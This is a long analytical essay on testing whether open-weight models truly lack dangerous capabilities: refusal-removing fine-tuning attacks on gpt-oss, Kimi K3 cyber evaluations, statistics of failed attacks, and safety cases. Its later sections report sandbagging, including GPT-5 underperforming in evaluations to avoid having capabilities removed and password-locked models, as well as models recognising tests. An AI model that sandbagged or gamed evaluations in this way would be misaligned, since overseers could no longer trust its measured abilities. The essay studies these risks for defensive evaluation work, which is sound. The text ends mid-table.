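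The most effective attack was a kind of fine-tuning that borrows tricks from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples. It was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, so testers who used only this attack would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. A developer who had run only a weak attack could have missed this and reported a near-complete success. When the researchers limited an attack to 64 training steps, with only 2% of the examples harmful, and tuned a defence called Booster against it, one Qwen model's harmfulness score after the attack dropped from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, every configuration of the defences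 they tuned ended at 0.82 or higher.

TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests after tampering, so its scores don't directly show whether a missing capability would stay missing. Hossain and colleagues note that the suite could also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, though they did not do this. A standard for proving absence could reuse the suite's search for attack settings and replace the harmfulness score with a test of the capability.

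### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss: biology

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement learning system the company uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After they adjusted the settings, the model refused almost nothing and still scored as well as before on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

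For the biology arm, they then trained the model to use a web browser while it worked on specialist tasks. The training material included public and internal biology question sets and data OpenAI had used for Deep Research, its web research product. They added the error-finding exercises described earlier because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. During the tests, they blocked some websites so the model could not look up the answers.

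The comparison models were o3, in a version without refusals, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Correcting published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
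| Correcting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

In the first test, the model scored zero as released because it refused every question. After the attack, it scored above an approximate expert baseline of 20%, which shows why testers need to remove the refusals. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model gave no further improvement.

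SecureBio ran four more tests. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After similar training to remove refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They suggest that an attacker might gain little in the short term by adding biology data back. The result could also mean that the cuts were too small to leave the model lacking much biology knowledge.

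### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss: cybersecurity

The cyber arm used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds and exploits a deliberate flaw to obtain hidden text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 of them, giving it a command terminal, standard security tools and a web browser. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

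The training raised scores on the professional challenges by less than the measurement uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Every model failed on the practice networks.

Neither of the changes that had helped in biology could help much with the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. It failed mostly through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general skills of this kind, so further training on security puzzles added little.

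Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model. They also had it propose several next actions and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

They also considered an attacker who simply keeps trying, and modelled the share of challenges solved after k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p is 10%, a model needs 14 independent attempts to reach a 75% success rate, but it needs 174 if it tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the scores for gpt-oss that it would take 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

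Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone who had to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not a well-funded group searching a copy of the software for flaws on its own computers. An attack budget for cybersecurity therefore needs to include the number of attempts the attacker gets, which should depend on whether failed attempts would be noticed.

### Two questions and a release decision

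Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. It says the release would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The model card attributes only the first conclusion to the advisory group.

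OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision, and that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

The first question is close to what an absence standard would test. OpenAI removed the refusals, trained for the capability, added tools and tried several ways of getting more out of the model. That is a much harder test than most open-weight models have faced. But it did not include a reference model that had never learned the material. o4-mini could not serve as one because it had been trained on more of the biology. The attack budget was also loosely defined. The seven-figure sum for computing was only an example, and Wallace and colleagues do not report what their own runs cost.

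### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR has published an account of its role, which was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, could improve the attack or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, and then met OpenAI's researchers. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it removed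 one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct published procedures. It was the only one of the four existing biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a flaw in it could have changed the verdict.

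By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations:

- It checked ProtocolQA, found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, and retested every model on a corrected version.
- It added training exercises that resembled ProtocolQA, which gave the attack a better chance of raising the score.
- It showed how performance changed with more computing at the time of the test.
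- It described the attacker's assumed computing, skills and data.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability.

These changes were substantial, and the first two affect whether the attack was strong enough and whether the test could detect its effect. METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 on the full list, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish and explain clear criteria for the High level. METR considers this only partly addressed. OpenAI explained why it had kept ProtocolQA but said that it decides whether a model is High through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore comment on the quality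 of the attack but not check that the result fell below a threshold set in advance.

The published figures do not establish what a score of 54% on ProtocolQA represents or whether it was the threshold. The model card describes it as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fine-tuned model scored below 54%, but both questions would matter a good deal for a model that scored closer to it.

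METR also notes that the assumed attacker does not cover cases such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The company would intend no harm, but its model could be much more capable than the one OpenAI tested. A standard that sets the budget by the most capable group likely to modify and share a model would have to include that company.

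### What the Inkling tests left out

A year later, Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models for a similar purpose. It released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. It reports that these versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

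Four outside organisations also tested the original models before release. FAR.AI covered weapons and cybersecurity, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI tested for general misuse and for harm to vulnerable users. None found a capability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines describes the fine-tuning as a study of "worst-case capabilities", but reports training the models only for compliance. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the same models as "refusal-suppressed variants" intended to estimate latent capability. Neither document mentions further training in biology or hacking, or specifies which tools these variants could use. Of the seven steps, the company reports the second but not the third.

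This matters less if the claim is that Inkling adds little to what people can already download. Compliance training gives reasonable support for that claim, because an attacker could also train the other models for the capability, and Inkling would have to respond unusually well to such training to overtake them. The gpt-oss results also suggest that the missing step might have changed little, since most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from the browser and the removal of refusals.

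Compliance training is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. A model that has never read the relevant papers will do badly even when it is willing to help, so the test should measure how quickly it improves after someone gives it the papers. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, had to fine-tune their filtered models on thousands of papers to find out how long the filter's effect would last. Removing the refusals alone would have shown only how well the models performed before that fine-tuning.

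Outsiders also have to take the results largely on trust. The model card gives scores for reasoning, coding and refusals but none for the weapons or cyber tests, so a reader cannot tell how far below a threshold the variants were, or whether "comparable" means a difference of one point or ten.

The model's size offers some protection. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, and the full version needs at least 2 terabytes. Tse and colleagues argue that such requirements concentrate the risk from the largest open-weight models among well-resourced actors. This affects the attack budget, because a hobbyist may be unable to fine-tune the model at home, although a group that can rent the hardware still could.

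### How a test can understate the risk

Most mistakes in an attack test make the model look safer than it is. Testers who choose poor settings, run out of time or damage the model will record a lower score than a better attacker would. Booster's apparent success shows how large the error can be when the attack is too small.

The training data may be too weak. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. The cyber set covered cryptography puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not continue the model's pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which they say might have added more than reinforcement learning did. For a standard that requires proof of absence, this is the most important attack to add, because it tests whether the filter's effect can be reversed.

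An attack test may give the model tools that are too simple. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser and a terminal, but Wallace and colleagues cite research in which models did better when software helped them keep track of their progress and pass subtasks to other models. An outside reviewer recommended a more elaborate setup across all the tests, but OpenAI tried only part of this because it expected limited gains from the rest. Attackers can keep improving their tools for years after the release, even if OpenAI's choice was a sensible use of a few weeks.

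Time limits have a similar effect. OpenAI's rules for reviewers excluded any recommendation that would take a month to carry out, however useful. Zloczower and colleagues pointed out that an attacker has no such deadline. A developer can at least publish how the score changed over the course of the attack. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, a pass is much less reassuring than if it had been flat for the second half of the run.

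Testers could also check how strong their attacks are by trying them on a model whose capability is known to be suppressed rather than absent. Che and colleagues have published 64 of their models, which started with the biology knowledge and then had it suppressed to varying degrees. A team could attack some of these before the release candidate. If it cannot bring the circuit-breaking model from 26% back to near 66%, its failure to restore a capability in the candidate is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

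## Judging whether the results show absence

Suppose skilled testers have used the whole attack budget and the model still scores below the threshold. Someone then has to decide whether the failed attacks are good enough evidence that the capability is absent.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

If one attack within the budget reaches the threshold, the capability is present, however many other attacks failed. If every attack the testers try fails, they know only that those attacks did not work. In the notation used earlier, the standard concerns the highest score that any attack in A(B) could produce. The highest score among the attacks tried is only a lower bound on that score, and may be much lower.

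*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more thorough testing of the same kind cannot turn this lower bound into an upper one. In its example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first team had measured how well the model worked with their own scaffolding, which was far below its limit.

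Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could settle whether people can misuse an existing model, provided the testers are better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. They add that publishing the weights puts attackers on essentially the same footing as the testers. An absence standard requires somewhat less of testers, because they only have to match an attacker with a stated budget. But they also have to match that attacker's future methods, which the first GPT-4 Turbo testers lacked.

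When the threshold is a test score, a success also needs checking. If testers try many attacks and keep the best score, luck tends to inflate that score. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly on average, and chance typically moves the score by 5 points. If testers try 40 attack settings that make no real difference, and the luck in each run is independent, the best of the 40 scores will be around 61, close to the threshold of 64 used in earlier examples. Testers should repeat the winning attack on fresh questions before counting it as a success.

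### What a run of failures can establish

Some attacks work only some of the time, so testers repeat them. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p on each try and that the tries are independent. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were higher than this bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n the bound is close to 3/n.

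A low success rate per try is still not absence, because an attacker can try again. At 1% per try, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The last column below gives the same probability for each upper bound.

| Failed tries, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
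| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 41 | 7% | Over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be fairly sure that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, testers would need about 5,840 failures in a row. They need about 58 more failures for each extra try the attacker gets. Running that many tests is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for simulated network attacks that take hours, let alone for laboratory trials.

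The number of trials is also easy to overstate. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial would mean restarting the campaign with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. By that measure, most attack tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss contain a handful of trials.

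These formulas account only for chance within one attack, not for attacks that nobody tried. If the first GPT-4 Turbo testers had run their set-up thousands more times, they would have estimated its success rate very precisely, at about 5%, and still missed the 71%. An attack that fails in all 299 attempts probably has a success rate below 1%, but a different attack on the same model may work nine times out of ten.

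Kaur weighs a failed campaign by asking how often it would have succeeded if the capability had been there. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have the capability and appears to succeed against 10% of models that don't, perhaps because the grader is too lenient. If it fails against a new model, the odds that this model has the capability fall by a factor of nine, for example from even to 1 to 9. If a dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and a safe one half as often, a passive test would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide as much evidence. If the campaign also appeared to succeed against 85% of models without the capability, its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

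The 90% success rate has to be measured on models known to have the capability, such as the suppressed models that Che and colleagues published. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The rate applies to the candidate only if any capability hidden in it is hidden in much the same way as in these control models. An attack that works on every control may still miss a capability hidden in a new way.

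### One success and 41 failures: Kimi K3

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July, days before Moonshot had promised to release the weights. The institutes were comparing K3 with other models and did not set a threshold for release. But one test produced a single success and the other produced none, so the assessment shows how to count each kind of result.

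The first test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave K3 initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities, averaged step 11, and the leading US models averaged step 28.5.

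K3 would have failed an absence standard that named this attack as the capability and set the threshold at one completion, even though its other nine attempts were unsuccessful. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. TechInformed rightly observed that one completion doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack real networks, but an attacker who can pay for repeated attempts doesn't need reliability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models and $46 for GLM-5.2. If a K3 run cost $85 and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost $850 on average.

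The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, setting off alerts carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the end. The institutes concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A standard meant to protect well-defended networks would need a harder test, because K3's result on this one does not show whether it could attack them.

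*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the second test, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it, then tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. The benchmark records progress on 16 measures, up to arbitrary code execution, or running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

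This result is strong evidence that K3, as tested, was well below those models. A model with a 20-in-41 chance of succeeding at each task would fail all of them about once in a trillion times if the tasks were independent. Even a large allowance for dependence would not change that conclusion. The result is much weaker evidence that K3 cannot achieve code execution at all.

Applied to 41 failures, the formula gives an upper bound of 7%, but this limits only K3's average success rate over tasks of this kind. If K3 could exploit each of two flaws half the time and the others never, it would still score zero a quarter of the time, and an attacker would need only those two flaws.

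The 41 tasks are also not independent. They all come from one piece of software, and Lee and Brumley found that success depended heavily on the type of flaw. Several publicly available models made some progress on one type, but none got beyond the early stages on flaws in V8's compiler. A model that fails on one compiler flaw will probably fail on another for the same reason, so the second failure adds little information.

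Kaur uses a standard correction for such clustering, dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar tasks and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the V8 tasks fell into groups of about 14 with a correlation of 0.1, the 41 tasks would count as about 18 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 7% to about 15%. The group size and correlation in this example are invented. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, and no such correction would account for flaws in other software.

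Results also depend on the test set-up. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 did not achieve code execution in the standard set-up, but it did on one flaw when they ran it through OpenAI's command-line tool. Someone who saw only the standard results would have recorded a zero for a model that could do the task.

The most important limit is that K3 may not have been tested after further training. CAISI's account mentions no fine-tuning, and the institutes ran only a selective set of tests because of the way K3 was hosted. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so removing refusals might have changed the results little, but training it to develop exploits could have changed them much more. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards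 block advanced hacking requests. This is speculation based on an accusation by a US official. If it is right, K3 is weak partly because it lacked suitable training material, which an attacker might be able to supply.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports more mixed results from tests on a copy of K3 that Irregular hosted itself. K3 solved several of the shorter challenges, including some in browser exploitation. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve a challenge in its set of multi-stage attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It had no verified successes in open-ended research on real targets. These results are consistent with the zero on V8 because the tasks differ in difficulty. A claim that K3 "cannot exploit browsers" would therefore be true on one team's tasks and false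 on another's, so a standard has to specify the tasks.

Moonshot tried to limit the cyber capabilities of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from its training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the new model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. It still did better than K3. Nobody has independently verified the figures. Even if they are accurate, they show a reduction in capability, and meeting an absence standard would depend only on whether 81.0% is below the threshold.

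### Margins, effort curves and second teams

A standard can allow for attacks that the testers missed by setting the passing score below the threshold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends such a safety margin because test results are only lower bounds on what a model can do. On the invented biology test with a threshold of 64, a standard might allow 4 points for measurement error and 10 for better attacks in future, so a model would have to score below 50 to pass.

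The 10 points are a judgment, unlike the 4, which can come from statistics. That judgment could be based on how far the scores of older open-weight models rose in the years after release, as people found better prompts, tools and training methods. A margin of this kind cannot make up for a weak attack, because it only allows for improvements on a strong one. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 66 points on the first attempt alone, and hardly any useful model would pass with a margin that large.

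Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of a related idea, the "safety buffer" in some companies' policies, which relies on milder warning signs appearing before a dangerous capability does. They argue that the gap may be small, or that both may appear at once. Scores under attack could also jump with little warning. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a task may look far from completing it, then succeed once someone supplies the missing piece in a prompt. A margin is more convincing if scores have been rising gradually with effort, which testers can check by plotting one against the other.

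McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) drew such effort curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. They let the models use far more tokens than published tests usually allow, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual token limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets, so a limit that was generous for one generation may understate what the next can do.

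A flat curve is better evidence of absence than one that is still rising, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test itself can flatten it. The model may have hit a time limit, lost track of earlier work or had no chance to correct a mistake. In their main tests, telling the models whether each answer was correct helped most on tasks where that information could guide a further search. A tester should give the model whatever feedback an attacker would have. Someone attacking a computer can often see at once whether an attempt worked, while someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to find out.

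Curves are harder to interpret when a task is a chain of steps. In UK AISI's tests on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. As TechInformed notes, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work. But it may be only one obstacle away from going much further. Testers could check this by starting the model just beyond the step where it stalled.

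McFadyen and colleagues varied only how much computing the model used while answering. An absence standard also needs a curve showing how the score changes with training effort, since an attacker with the weights can pay for both more training and more computing per answer. Testers can't afford to measure every combination. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This could free computing for further attacks, which would still need their own tests because a stable estimate applies only to the attack that produced it.

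A second red team, a separate group of testers who attack the model, can look for attacks that the first one missed. If each team has a 70% chance of finding an attack that exists, three independent teams have only about a 3% chance of all missing it. Real teams are less independent than that because they read the same papers and use the same software, so they could all miss an attack outside their shared knowledge. Choosing teams with different backgrounds and keeping them from comparing notes until they have finished would help. The difference between their best scores then suggests how much higher another team might score. If the second team beats the first by 15 points, a third might well beat the second, and a 10-point margin is probably too small.

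### Setting out the argument for inability

None of these measures can show that the testers chose the right tasks. Safety engineers handle such judgments in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers update them from the start of a system's development until they decommission it.

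*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for arguing that a model is incapable of causing unacceptable cyber harm even with no safeguards. The argument moves from a broad claim to specific results in three steps. At each step, the developer must also list "defeaters", reasons why the claim might not follow from the evidence.

| Step | Example from the template | What could defeat it |
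|---|---|---|
| From the overall claim to ways of causing harm | The model might help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure | Some attack methods are secret, so the list may be incomplete |
| From ways of causing harm to test tasks | Two sets of hacking puzzles, with scores matched to people at different skill levels | The developer may choose tasks on which the model does badly, and separate scores may miss what the skills achieve together |
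| From test tasks to results | With the model's help, the non-expert does not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Attackers may have better tools or training data, or the model may underperform deliberately |

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest ways to cause serious harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They account for better-equipped attackers partly by setting conservative thresholds as a safety margin. They also want testers to keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain, and then have an independent reviewer check the records.

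The template treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, and they suggest that later versions assign probabilities. Doing so could make a persuasive document look much weaker. If an argument depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

The template covers familiar attacks by testing for them, but nobody can write a test for an attack that has not been invented. For new attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring, revising the safety case when something new appears and, in an emergency, taking the model offline. Developers cannot take a model offline once its weights are public. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and say that such a release may need more foresight, which is a strong reason for a wider margin.

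An argument that Kimi K3 cannot attack weakly defended networks would fail at the third step, because the model did so once. An argument that it cannot achieve code execution in V8 would be consistent with the 41 failures, but incomplete, because the developer could not show that anyone had tried to train the model for the task.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A release rule with only two outcomes forces someone to treat weak evidence as proof of either danger or absence. A rule with three avoids this, provided that the standard fixes the conditions before testing starts:

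- **Fail:** an attack within the budget reaches the threshold. If the threshold is a test score, the attack must reach it again on fresh questions, because the first score may have been luck. If the threshold is completing a long task that a model could not finish by guessing, one confirmed completion is enough.
- **Pass:** the best score is below the threshold by the full safety margin, and extra effort has stopped raising it. The same attacks have restored the capability in a control model where it was only suppressed, and a separate team has not done materially better. The safety case answers every defeater anyone has raised.
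- **Inconclusive:** any other result.

The invented biology test, with a threshold of 64 and a passing score below 50, shows how the rule would work. The example assumes that the models meet every condition not mentioned in the table.

| Model | Best score after attack | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 66 when repeated on fresh questions | Fail |
| B | 58 | Effort curve flat | Inconclusive, because it is inside the margin |
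| C | 44 | Effort curve still rising | Inconclusive |
| D | 41 | The attacks also failed on the control model | Inconclusive |
| E | 41 | Effort curve flat, and the attacks worked on the control model | Pass |

Models D and E have the same score but different verdicts, because only E's testers showed that their attacks could find a hidden capability. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones once within the token limit, so it would fail if the threshold were one completion. If the threshold were code execution in V8, the result would be inconclusive.

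An inconclusive result should block publication of the weights, at least for capabilities that could cause very large-scale harm. Kaur's decision rule gives one reason. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, that takes three failed campaigns of the stronger kind described above, each of which cuts the odds by a factor of nine. If the release is 10,000 times as harmful, five failed campaigns are needed. The ratio of harms is high for open weights because a release, unlike a delay, is permanent. It would be much lower for a capability that could do only limited damage, and a standard could then accept weaker evidence.

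The developer should also bear the burden of doubt because it is best able to resolve that doubt. It has the training records and the computing power to run more attacks, and it chooses when to release. If a result is inconclusive, it can strengthen the attack, commission another team, or offer the model in the meantime as a hosted service with safeguards it controls.

Fixing the conditions for release in advance limits how much a developer has to show. Nobody can prove absence, so a developer that had to remove all doubt could never release a model. Delay also harms the researchers, businesses and defenders who would have used it. Doubt counts against release until the developer meets the conditions. After that, anyone who still objects should have to produce a working attack or identify a condition that the evidence does not meet, since a better attack is possible for every model.

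## Checking that the evidence can be trusted

A model can meet every condition for passing and still have the dangerous capability. It may have performed below its ability, or the developer may have trained it to fail the kind of question the testers were likely to ask. The developer may also publish different weights from the ones the testers attacked, or describe a data filter it never applied. Repeating the same attacks would not expose most of these problems, so a standard needs separate checks for them.

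### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is when a model performs worse on a test than it can, whether the model or its developer causes it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer that hides a capability from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. A developer can also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that shallow unlearning, or training that removes only explicit refusals, could leave a model that quietly underperforms.

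Some models have underperformed without anyone training them to. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged during evaluations to avoid having capabilities removed. The goals testers wrote into the model's instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so this is evidence that GPT-5 can sandbag when its instructions give it a reason, but not that it does so in ordinary tests.

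To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each closed developer did best.

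Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on a model's unprompted recognition of tests, and they did not measure whether recognition changes its behaviour. The effect may be small, since *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding remarks about being tested to open-weight models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers.

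Testers can search a model's written reasoning for such remarks, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. In UK AISI figures given in the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A single awareness score can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs of measures.

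A more direct check is to see whether the label on a test changes the score. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a design in which a model gets harmless tasks with and without a note presenting them as a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that does worse with the note is probably holding back. This check is harder to run with real questions about pathogens, because the subject alone may reveal the kind of test.

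On multiple-choice tests, a very low score can be a sign that a model is hiding what it knows. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychologists, who use it to test whether patients are exaggerating an impairment. Someone who knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so someone who does much worse must know enough to avoid the correct answers. On 200 questions, a model that was guessing would get 37 or fewer right only about 2% of the time. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, which would leave their scores near chance. Models can also aim for a particular score when asked to, and those that follow instructions well are more prone to it, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). A score at chance could therefore come from a model that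 lacks the knowledge or from one that is hiding it.

### Why fine-tuning is a stronger check than prompting

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models by training each one to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords.

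Fine-tuning pushes the model directly towards correct answers, so testers don't have to search for a prompt that unlocks the ability. However, Greenblatt and colleagues found that it worked much less well when the training examples were poor. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the model's hidden ability. This could be a serious problem for a model that knows more than the experts who write the examples.

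The hidden abilities in these experiments may also have been unusually easy to recover. In a small artificial task, recovering an ability took two to four times as many examples when models had learned to hide it from the start of training as when they had learned to hide it later, though the total was still small.

### An audit that mostly failed

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could tell which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest, and gave some of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors were a blue team of three or four people. They had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could fine-tune them. They also had a small honest model for comparison.

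The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model | 25% | 96% |
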